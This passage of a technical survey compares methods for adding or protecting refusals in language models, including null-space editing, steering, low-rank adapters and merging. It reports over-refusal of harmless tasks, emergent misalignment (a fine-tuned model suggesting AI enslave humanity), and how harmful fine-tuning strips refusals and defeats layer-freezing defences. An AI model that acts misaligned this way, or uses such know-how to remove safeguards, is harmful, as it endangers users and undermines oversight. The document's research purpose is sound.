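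AlphaEdit still damaged facts it was not meant to change. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it inserted 98.9% of the new facts, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Neighbouring facts are a hard test because they involve closely related subjects, whose inputs probably resemble the ones the edit is meant to change.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code. Their scores for inserted and neighbouring facts were close to the originals, at 99.3% and 69.0% respectively for Llama 3. They couldn't reproduce the reported scores for the consistency of generated text, and left the discrepancy unresolved. In their tests on newer models, the method's advantage was uneven, which they attribute to assumptions about model architecture built into this kind of editing.

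In a test of up to 10,000 sequential edits, AlphaEdit's performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. The null space has a limited number of dimensions, and AlphaEdit computes it only once, so later edits must share it with earlier ones. This limit may matter less for refusals, where an editor usually makes one change rather than thousands.

Large numbers of factual edits worsened the models' refusal behaviour on XSTest, which contains both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous. General ability also declined. The protected sample consisted of Wikipedia facts, so the constraint did not directly protect refusals.

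### Steering refusals with AlphaSteer

*AlphaSteer* applies the same projection to activation steering. Ordinary steering adds a fixed refusal vector r to every activation h. AlphaSteer computes the added vector from the activation itself:

h' = h + λΔPh,

where λ sets the strength. The editor builds P from activations on harmless prompts, so Ph, and therefore the added vector, is close to zero for inputs that resemble them. The editor then fits Δ by least squares so that ΔPh is close to r for harmful prompts. Δ is thus both the detector and the steering vector. The method treats a fixed percentage of the eigenvalues, the smallest ones, as zero. The size of the null space is therefore the editor's choice, and some of its directions may carry information about harmless prompts.

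The *AlphaSteer* experiments tested the method against seven kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each table cell lists the percentage of jailbreaks the model resisted, the percentage of harmless XSTest questions it answered, and its GSM8K accuracy.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed refusal vector | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 / 92.4 / 81 | 100 / 4.0 / 65 | 91.9 / 91.2 / 84 |
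| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 / 97.2 / 96 | 100 / 71.6 / 1 | 97.3 / 95.6 / 95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.7 / 82.0 / 79 | 99.4 / 6.0 / 0 | 98.2 / 79.2 / 79 |

AlphaSteer gained most of the fixed vector's protection with a small fraction of its capability loss. It still affected some harmless prompts. All three models answered slightly fewer harmless XSTest questions and did slightly worse on ordinary instructions than their unsteered versions. The GSM8K scores are all whole numbers, which would be consistent with a sample of only 100 questions, so losses of a few points could be indistinguishable from noise.

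The fixed vector is a weak baseline here, because a strength that leaves Qwen with 1% on GSM8K has broken the model. A lower strength might have stopped nearly as many jailbreaks with much less loss of ability. The comparison with CAST, Lee and colleagues' conditional steering method, is also weak. CAST scored 0% on GSM8K in all three models, apparently because its detector misclassified mathematics problems as harmful requests, and a better detector threshold would probably have avoided this. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, CAST barely lowered MMLU accuracy. Tests at a range of strengths provide more useful evidence. In those, AlphaSteer kept its ability scores as resistance to jailbreaks rose, while the other methods lost ability. The experiments didn't cover reasoning models or models larger than these.

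### AlphaSteer against a simple gate

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, compared AlphaSteer with a simpler way to protect harmless inputs. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each layer to estimate how much an activation resembles toxic text. The estimate, g, lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a gate on any steering method T:

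h' = (1 − g)h + gT(h).

If g is 0.1, the activation moves a tenth of the way to its steered value.

They held every method to the same limits on capability loss. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3% of its original value. Within those limits, they chose the setting with the least toxic output for each method. The table shows the resulting toxicity scores, in percent.

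| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Fixed addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| Fixed addition with gate | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |

AlphaSteer was less effective than gated addition in all three models, and in two of them it was also less effective than fixed addition, which has no protection for harmless inputs. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also found AlphaSteer less effective than their gated methods when they varied the steering strength, so this ranking doesn't depend on this particular budget.

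They attribute the result to overfitting. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, AlphaSteer's matrix has about 16.8 million entries to learn, while a gate has only 4,097 parameters per layer. They trained every method on 32 sentences of each kind. That few harmless sentences can define only a few dozen protected directions out of more than a thousand, which makes the null-space constraint weak. The task was also to reduce toxicity, whereas AlphaSteer was designed to make models refuse jailbreaks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a gate works better when data are scarce, but it doesn't show which method would work better with thousands of examples.

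### Training within the null space

Developers more often add refusals by training than by steering. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the projection to reinforcement learning. In its method, NSPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a safety classifier scores them. Training then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. At each step, NSPO replaces the gradient G (the change training would otherwise make to a layer's weights) with GP. Since GPK = 0 at every step, the total update also leaves the protected outputs unchanged.

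Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never works against the safety objective, because the overlap between the original and projected gradients is ‖GÛ‖², which can't be negative. If the overlap is close to zero, however, training makes little progress. In the three-dimensional example, the projected row has a squared length of 0.81, compared with 1.10 for the original, so most of the update remains.

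The proof assumes plain gradient descent. Common optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can push a projected gradient out of the null space. For example, if the only free direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the optimizer rescales a gradient along it to (1, 1), the result has a component of 0.2 along the protected direction (0.8, −0.6). Projecting again after the rescaling would remove this component.

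Niu and colleagues built P from 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, with a cut-off of 0.0005, and trained two models on about 11,000 safety examples. They compared NSPO with several other methods. DPO on safety labels is ordinary preference training without general data. W-DOOR trains the model towards safe answers and away from harmful ones. BFPO also uses preference training, but it balances safety with helpfulness and mixes in general data. The harmful rates below are averages over seven safety tests.

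| Training | Llama 3 8B: harmful | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful | Qwen2.5 7B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 75.4% | 10.7% | 81.7% |
| DPO on safety labels | 4.3% | 62.6% | 11.3% | 80.7% |
| W-DOOR | 6.3% | 71.1% | 3.8% | 57.9% |
| BFPO | 6.7% | 78.3% | 8.0% | 83.9% |
| NSPO | 3.1% | 76.4% | 3.2% | 82.0% |

In Llama 3, safety-only DPO cut GSM8K accuracy by 12.9 points, while NSPO caused no measurable loss. NSPO also reduced harmful responses more, so a weaker edit doesn't explain its smaller accuracy loss.

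Qwen lost only 1 point after the same DPO training, but it became no safer, so W-DOOR is the better comparison for that model. W-DOOR reduced harmful responses almost as much as NSPO did, but it lowered the GSM8K score by 23.8 points.

BFPO had the highest GSM8K scores in both models, which suggests that mixing general data into the training can preserve math ability at least as well as a projection. Its 1.9-point lead over NSPO in Llama 3 is within the noise if we treat the scores as independent. BFPO also changed safety much less, lowering Llama 3's rate of harmful responses by 1.1 points compared with 4.6 for NSPO. We can't tell from these figures how much capability a model would lose if BFPO reduced harmful responses as much as NSPO did.

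The methods in the table differ in much more than the projection. To isolate its effect, Niu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning without it. With no constraint, training made the models much safer but damaged their general abilities. With the usual KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original predictions, training preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety gain. NSPO kept most of the safety gain and most of the abilities. This is the strongest evidence that the projection itself helps, but they tried only one strength of the KL penalty, and a weaker one might have given a better balance.

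The ability tests partly favour NSPO, because the mathematics in its protected sample came from the GSM8K dataset. Llama 3's score fell from 27.6% to 27.1% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The largest drop was on AlpacaEval, a test of following everyday instructions, where the model's win rate over a weak older model fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. None of the seven ability tests was designed to detect false refusals, so this drop could mean the model became more cautious, less capable, or both.

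Niu and colleagues report that a larger protected sample preserves general ability better but weakens the safety training, as the theory predicts. The detailed results for Qwen are less clear. As the sample grew from 512 examples to 2,048, the average ability score rose from 58.8 to 59.3 and 59.4, then fell to 59.2. The average harmful rate rose from 4.1% to 4.9%, then fell to 4.8% and 4.5%. Changing the eigenvalue cut-off by a factor of 100 moved average ability by only 0.2 points.

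The content of the sample also mattered little. Qwen scored 83.2% on GSM8K when the sample contained only code and 82.9% when it contained only mathematics. Code and mathematics may share many directions, so that protecting one also protects the other. Or this training might have done little damage to Qwen's mathematics even without the protection. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3, where safety-only DPO did serious damage, would better test how much the sample matters.

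Results from NSPO also show that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the damage it does. Niu and colleagues found that training with NSPO moved the model's weights further from the original than training without the constraint, but changed its activations on general prompts less. They judged this from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances, but the finding fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a constrained edit had to be larger to have the same effect. The projection adds little computation. A training step on Llama 3 took 84.8 seconds, compared with 81.2 without the constraint and 108.5 with the KL penalty.

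### Choosing a correction for each token

*DNAlign* (Dang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes activations while the model runs. A small network, trained on human preference data, predicts from the model's current state how good the finished response will be. Before each new token, the method searches for a correction u that raises this prediction, using 100 small steps and a penalty on large corrections. It then adds Pu to the activations.

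DNAlign's projection gives a weaker guarantee than AlphaSteer's, despite the similar notation. AlphaSteer applies P to the input, so a protected activation produces no correction, while DNAlign applies P to the correction, which limits its direction but doesn't make it zero on harmless prompts. In the three-dimensional example, DNAlign could add (0, 0, 0.9) to the protected input (1, 0, 0), giving (1, 0, 0.9). The first two coordinates are unchanged, but any later part of the model that uses the third will behave differently.

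The method also defines its protected directions more loosely. It protects the k directions along which activations on neutral prompts are largest and lets the correction change the rest. Dang and colleagues use 20,000 neutral prompts in a model with 4,096 dimensions and say that the resulting activations span the whole space. If so, the exact null space contains only the zero vector, and the correction can always disturb some directions that neutral prompts use. The projection was unstable when the sample had fewer prompts than the model had dimensions. Its error reached 2.9 with 3,000 prompts and settled at about 0.01 with 5,000 or more.

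DNAlign was tested on two 7-billion-parameter models, using a dataset of harmful and harmless requests. RE-Control, the closest alternative, also adjusts activations during generation. Average reward comes from a model trained to predict human preferences, and overall quality is a model judge's score from 1 to 10.

| Model | Measure | Unedited | RE-Control | DNAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | Average reward | 0.14 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
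| Vicuna 7B | Overall quality | 5.36 | 5.94 | 6.16 |
| Qwen 7B | Average reward | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 7B | Overall quality | 7.15 | 7.25 | 7.38 |

DNAlign's reward scores are less impressive than they look, because the method searches for high reward and the same reward model supplied the targets for training its network. The quality scores, which come from a different model, improved less. On prompts from a toxic-text dataset not used to build the method, Qwen's average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The improvement therefore extends beyond the training data, but the same reward model scored this test too.

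Dang and colleagues didn't run standard tests of mathematics, coding or knowledge. They measured how well knowledge was preserved mainly by comparing the wording of each response with an answer that people preferred, but a response can share most of its words with a good answer and still get a key fact wrong. On some harmless datasets, the judge rated DNAlign's responses slightly below the unedited model's. How much capability a model loses with DNAlign is therefore still largely unknown. DNAlign also took 124 minutes to answer 1,000 prompts one at a time, compared with 51 for the unedited model, though the gap shrank to about 2 minutes in batches of ten.

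## Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) limits how many independent directions training can change in each weight matrix. If refusal depends on only a few directions, a tight limit should let training change it with little damage to other abilities. Unlike a null-space constraint, a LoRA doesn't require a sample of the inputs to protect.

### How an adapter works

The editor keeps the original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, and the layer uses

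W' = W + (α/r)BA.

Here r is the rank, and α is a constant that scales the change. B and A together contain r(d + k) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192, or about 0.05% as many. A rank-64 adapter adjusts 524,288, or about 3%.

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the adapter adds αb(a·x) to the layer's output on an input x. This change always lies along b, and its size is proportional to one feature of the input, a·x. Suppose α = 1, a = (1, 0, −1) and b = (0.5, 2). For the input (3, 1, 1), a·x = 2, so the output shifts by (1, 4). For (2, 5, 2), a·x = 0, so the output stays the same.

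Directional ablation is also a rank-1 edit, but an editor calculates it from recorded activations, whereas training an adapter fits the vectors a and b to examples. After training, the editor can either add the product of a and b to the weight matrix W, which keeps the model at its original speed, or store the product separately and switch it on and off.

### The safety tax under full training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability reasoning models lose when safety training has no limit on rank. They fine-tuned every weight of three 32-billion-parameter models, all built from the same Qwen model, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which each harmful request is followed by one short, fixed thought and then a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

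The table shows results for one of the models, s1.1-32B. The first three columns give accuracy, and the last gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
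| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but average accuracy fell by 30.9 points, to below its level before the reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the requests harmfully, so the smaller drop partly reflects a smaller reduction in harmful answers.

In the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered it by 1.0 point in one model and reduced harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. In the other, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 8.1 points without making the model safer.

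Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this capability loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and others that build better safety data. *SAVeR²* (2026) first trains the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and applies reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked automatically. An adapter is simpler because the editor can keep the same data and training objective.

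### The same training through adapters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on smaller reasoning models, using two Qwen models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model 310 harmful requests and measured safety as the share of responses that a classifier judged safe. They measured reasoning with AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, using eight answers per question.

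Full training made the models safe but less accurate, while adapters largely preserved accuracy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best adapters matched or slightly exceeded the original on AIME and both programming tests, and scored slightly lower on GPQA. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, they scored about 0.03 below full training. In the 14-billion-parameter model, adapters were about as safe as full training but caused a small, persistent loss of reasoning accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the adapters because their results come from the best of ten saved versions, chosen after seeing the scores, so they partly reflect chance.

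Part of the safety tax may come from models refusing harmless tasks rather than losing ability. Some programming tests start the model's answer with a line introducing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this line because it made fully trained models write code that they would otherwise often have refused to write. The user loses the answer whether the model refuses or lacks the ability, but the remedies may differ. Adding harmless requests to the training data might fix the refusals, but it would not necessarily restore a lost ability.

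They also tried ranks 1, 4, 8 and 64 in the 14-billion-parameter model and found that rank 1 was enough. Reasoning accuracy fell as the rank rose, though ranks 1 and 8 differed very little. Rank 64 noticeably reduced accuracy on GPQA and made the model less safe than the lower ranks did.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that safety was poor at rank 64 because intermediate ranks are harder to optimize. The cause may instead be the multiplier α/r. They list a single value of α, 16. If they used it at every rank, the multiplier fell from 16 at rank 1 to 0.25 at rank 64, which would have weakened the larger adapter's training.

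Adapters on the MLP matrices alone did about as well as adapters on both the MLP and attention matrices, and they took less computation.

### Why spare rank does damage

Full training changed most layers in roughly 40 to 100 directions, although changing one direction was enough. Xue and Mirzasoleiman offer a theory of why the extra directions cause harm. It treats the model as a single matrix and assumes that reasoning and safety depend on separate sets of input directions. Under these assumptions, the weights used for reasoning respond only to noise in the safety data, so deleting them reduces the training error.

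An adapter of rank r has to divide its rank between two uses. If it spends q directions on learning the safety task and r − q on deleting reasoning weights, the remaining error is

s² Σ_{i>q} aᵢ² + n² Σ_{i>r−q} cᵢ².

Here s and n are the strengths of the signal and the noise in the safety data. The aᵢ are the sizes of the components that the safety task needs, and the cᵢ are the sizes of the components of the reasoning weights, both ordered from largest to smallest. If the signal is strong enough, the best strategy is to learn the whole safety task first. Any remaining rank can then reduce the error only by deleting components of the reasoning weights.

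The damage therefore grows with the surplus rank, r − q, and also depends on how many directions reasoning uses. Suppose safety needs one direction and reasoning uses 100 equally important ones. A rank-1 adapter deletes none of the reasoning directions, a rank-4 adapter deletes 3%, a rank-64 adapter deletes 63%, and full training deletes them all. If reasoning used only 10 directions, the rank-4 adapter would delete 30%.

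The theory is consistent with the small difference between ranks 1 and 8 if reasoning uses many directions. But real models aren't linear, and developers stop training long before reaching the theoretical optimum, so the percentages are only illustrative. The theory also assumes that safety and reasoning use separate directions, so it isn't evidence that they do.

### Ordinary instruction-tuned models

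Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that adapters lose their advantage over full training when the starting model is an ordinary instruction-tuned one, which answers without long reasoning. Their theory would predict this if the abilities at risk in such a model use fewer directions, because even a little surplus rank would then delete a large share of those directions.

But Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found a large advantage in three instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned the models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses. In a third condition, they trained all the weights on the same data mixed with 12,000 general examples. Each table cell gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test set, then accuracy on MMLU and MATH-500.

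| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 70.4 / 71.2 | 18.3 / 54.5 / 45.8 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 10.0 |
| All weights, safety data | 0.1 / 67.2 / 60.4 | 0.1 / 9.3 / 32.6 | 0.0 / 6.3 / 0.4 |
| All weights, mixed data | 16.3 / 68.8 / 61.4 | 15.3 / 63.4 / 42.0 | 29.4 / 55.5 / 14.4 |
| Adapter, safety data | 7.8 / 69.5 / 70.2 | 0.5 / 53.5 / 45.6 | 7.2 / 53.4 / 12.6 |

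The Llama results come closest to comparing the two methods at equal effect, since full training and adapter training on safety data both stopped nearly all the jailbreaks. Full training lowered MMLU accuracy by 45.1 points and MATH-500 accuracy by 13.2, while the adapter lowered them by 1.0 and 0.2.

A score of 9.3% on MMLU is well below the roughly 25% that guessing among four options would give, so forgetting can't explain it. Mou and colleagues read the responses and found that the fully trained models often refused harmless instructions. The adapter's main benefit may therefore have been to keep the model from refusing exam questions as well.

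With preference training (DPO), the adapters' advantage depended on the data used for full training. On safety data alone, full training cut MMLU accuracy to 11.8% in Llama and 0.2% in Mistral, while adapters kept it at 54.4% and 55.1%. But full training stopped more jailbreaks. In Mistral, almost none succeeded, compared with 40.0% with the adapter. On mixed data, full training did far less damage, and the adapters' advantage was small. In Qwen, 29.4% of jailbreaks succeeded with the adapter and 30.0% after full training on mixed data. Their MATH-500 scores were 71.6% and 69.2%, a difference within the noise for 500 problems if we treat the scores as independent. Adapters may therefore help most when full training would badly damage capabilities, which could partly reconcile these results with the exception. Full training with fewer steps or a lower learning rate might also have narrowed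 the gap.

Adapters kept working when Mou and colleagues trained them in three rounds, as a developer might when new jailbreaks appear. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.8 points.

It isn't clear why adapters do less damage. Mou and colleagues found that in most layers an adapter changed the weights more in total than full training did, yet moved activations less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. They attribute this to the direction of the weight changes. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the main directions of the adapters' changes typically scored below 0.1 against those of the original weights, compared with more than 0.4 for full training. But they compared only the eight largest of the thousands of directions in each matrix.

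Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that adapters overlapped less with the main directions of the original weights, though the difference was sometimes small. They tested whether this overlap causes the damage by removing the overlapping part of a trained adapter, then scaling up the rest to restore safety. In the 14-billion-parameter model, this raised scores on AIME and GPQA but slightly lowered them on one programming test. The mixed results suggest that overlap is not the main cause.

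### Small changes with broad effects

An adapter can preserve test scores and still change a model's behaviour well beyond the training topic. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws.

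According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical reflections, it proposed that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity.

This effect seems to have depended more on what the data implied about the model's character than on how much training the model received. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, in its summary of the original paper, that training on secure code had no such effect. The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports the same for insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The model still learned to write flawed code, but the examples no longer suggested that it was deceiving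 the user.

Limiting the rank doesn't prevent the effect, which also appears with rank-1 adapters. A rank-1 adapter adds αb(a·x), so it can write only along b, but it can do so on every input for which a·x isn't zero. If b represents a general trait, such as willingness to cause harm, that one direction is enough to change answers on every subject. Graham and colleagues' adapters spread a political leaning across topics in a similar way.

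*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested whether the adapter's rank affects misalignment. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50 and then fell. But the overall rate was only about 2%, and two questions accounted for most of it, so this is weak evidence for choosing any particular rank.

A follow-up paper, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, investigated how to keep the change narrow. It trained models to give bad medical advice, with a KL penalty for changing their behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The method worked for steering vectors and for adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. At both ranks, the edit stayed narrow only when training included the penalty.

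Without the penalty, training tends towards the broad change because that change fits the narrow task better. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the conference version of the work, found the general solution more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Adjusting the learning rate may not help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data, and none improved broad alignment without raising the training error.

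Someone who uses an adapter to add refusals or shift a value could have the same problem, though it may be less severe than in these experiments, which used harmful data. The KL penalty, like a null-space constraint, may also do little to protect behaviour that its examples don't cover.

### Refusals lost during later training

Adapters can also weaken refusals by accident. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained ordinary adapters on harmless data: GSM8K mathematics problems, medical questions (MedQA) and general instructions (OpenOrca). They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from three test sets.

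They compared these adapters with their own method, RefusalGuard, which keeps the weights fixed and trains small low-rank edits to the activations. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

λ‖P(h' − h)‖²,

where h is an activation before the edit, h' is the activation after it, and P keeps only the part of the change that lies in a small set of refusal directions. The model can learn freely along other directions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The compliance ranges cover the three test sets, and accuracy is on the task the model was trained for.

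| Training data | Harmful compliance, adapter | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, adapter | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.0–39.0% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 33.0–38.0% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard kept most refusals but lowered task accuracy by about 2 points. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two methods also differ in other ways, but Asif and Amiri also varied the penalty's weight, λ, while keeping the rest of RefusalGuard the same. Harmful compliance was 7% before training. It rose to 41% with no penalty and 12% with λ at 0.1, and stayed at 7% with λ at 0.5. Task performance was 78.1%, 77.2% and 74.9% respectively. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore prevented most of the rise in harmful compliance and lowered task performance by about 1 point,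 while raising it to 0.5 prevented the rest and lowered performance by about 2 more.

The tradeoff was larger when the training data was harmful. After training on ten harmful examples, a Llama model with an ordinary adapter complied with 69% to 75% of harmful requests, compared with at most 2% under RefusalGuard. However, RefusalGuard's GSM8K accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 76.0% for the ordinary adapter.

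Ten examples may be too few to show whether protecting refusal directions works against heavier training. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, published in October 2026, tested a related defence that freezes the layers where refusal seems to be located. To find them, the researchers trained adapters on harmful examples until the models stopped refusing. They then copied activations from each original model into its damaged version, one layer at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, refusals returned when they copied the activations from layer 15 or a later one.

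They then froze the first 18 layers and repeated the training on the rest. With 100 harmful examples, the refusal rate still fell from over 90% to 1% or less. Copying now restored refusals at layers 27 and 28, above the frozen part. The frozen layers still computed what they had before, but the later layers had learned to respond differently. Freezing early layers also failed to preserve refusals in five other models. An adapter can therefore change refusals by modifying layers other than those where they first seem to arise. This gives an editor some freedom in choosing layers but makes refusals harder to protect.

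Freezing reduced some of the harm. In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe fell from 89–95% to 23–63%. Counting only refusals would miss this improvement, because across the six models, the share of answers that neither refused nor were judged unsafe rose from 7% to 30%. Two-thirds of these answers contained a legal or ethical warning.

How well freezing preserved refusals depended heavily on the number of harmful examples. In Llama, it worked after training on ten harmful examples but not on 25. When 5% of a mixed training set was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may therefore protect a company against a customer who accidentally includes a few harmful examples, but not against someone who can choose how many to add.

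Deleting the two largest directions of each adapter's weight change restored refusals in four models after short training runs that changed only the attention matrices. This suggests that much of the damage lay in very few directions. In Llama, however, ordinary changes to the training made this repair less effective, and an attacker could defeat it by spreading the weight change over more directions.

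## Merging an edited model with the original

After editing a model, developers can try to reduce the capability loss by moving its weights partway back towards the original weights. This needs no training and very little computing power, because it is only arithmetic on two sets of weights they already have.

### Interpolation and task arithmetic

Let θ_original and θ_edited stand for all the weights of the two models. Linear interpolation mixes them weight by weight:

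θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_original + λθ_edited.

Setting λ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the edited one. If a weight is 0.50 in the original and 0.58 in the edited model, λ = 0.25 gives 0.52.

The formula can also be written as θ_original + λτ, where τ = θ_edited − θ_original is the weight difference left by the edit. Task arithmetic treats such differences as vectors that an editor can combine. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give the general form as

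θ_merged = θ_original + λ(α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …).

A positive α adds what one round of training taught the model, and a negative α subtracts it. With the difference left by safety training, a positive α should therefore add refusals and a negative α should remove them.

For some edits, merging is the same as making a weaker edit. Merging a fully ablated model with the original, with weight λ on the ablated model, gives the same weights as partial ablation at strength λ. Merging a model edited with a low-rank adapter with the original is the same as lowering the adapter's scaling factor. Merging offers something new only when a weaker edit would otherwise require different training, such as stopping sooner.

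### Why related models can be averaged

Averaging two networks trained separately from scratch usually produces one that works much worse than either. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Suppose the first unit in one network detects French and the second detects computer code, and the other network has them reversed. The two networks compute the same thing, but in their average both units respond equally to French and code, so the layer can no longer distinguish between them.

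Fine-tuned versions of one model inherit the same order of units. They tend to stay close enough that the loss (the error that training reduces) remains low along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng show that the loss at the midpoint of two models exceeds the average of their losses by at most (c/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where c is an upper limit on the loss's curvature. Halving the distance between the models cuts this bound to a quarter. The bound covers only the overall loss, so a particular behaviour such as refusal could still change abruptly along the line.

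### When merging beats a weaker edit

Suppose safety training raises a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 20% to 90% and lowers its score on a mathematics test by 8 points. The table shows two ways the merged models might behave.

| λ | Refusals, early saturation | Cost | Refusals, proportional | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 65% | 0.5 | 37.5% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2 | 55% | 4 |
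| 0.75 | 90% | 4.5 | 72.5% | 6 |
| 1 | 90% | 8 | 90% | 8 |

When refusals saturate early, the merge at λ = 0.5 keeps nearly all the new refusals with a quarter of the capability loss. In the proportional case, halving λ halves both the capability loss and the gain in refusals. A weaker edit that reached a 55% refusal rate would lose the same 4 points of capability, so merging has no advantage.

Early saturation alone doesn't show that merging is better than shorter training, because the effect of training might saturate early too. The editor has to compare the two at the same refusal rate, so merging is better here only if a model trained until it refused 88% of harmful requests would have lost more than 2 points.

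### Averaging to reduce the alignment tax

The use of averaging to reduce the alignment tax goes back to Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B (3 billion parameters) to give answers that a scoring model rated as helpful and harmless. As these ratings rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

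They then averaged the model with the version from before this training, and compared the result with early stopping, penalties for moving the weights, low-rank adapters and several other remedies. Every method that protected abilities also lowered reward somewhat, but averaging offered a better trade-off than nearly all the others, including early stopping, so merging was better than a weaker edit in this model. Mixing pretraining data into the training did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining data as alignment data.

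Lin and colleagues also tried averaging only some of the layers, and found that averaging the first 8 of the 26 improved both the reward and the abilities. They suggest that early layers compute basic features, such as representations of words, that both kinds of task can use. Their refined method therefore divides the model into three parts and gives each its own λ.

They applied this method to two public 7-billion-parameter models. In Zephyr-7B-β, the win rate against GPT-4 on everyday instructions rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. In a version of Zephyr built on Gemma, the win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5% and the reading score from 41.2 to 42.5. The gains in win rate are small enough to be noise. The paper's formula gives the trained model an average weight of 0.2. If the experiment followed that formula, a fifth of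 the weight change was enough to keep the full benefit, which would be a strong example of early saturation, though for general helpfulness and not for refusals.

### Accuracy, calibration and safety

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, treated all of post-training as the edit. They merged pretrained Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models with their instruction-tuned versions and measured accuracy and calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

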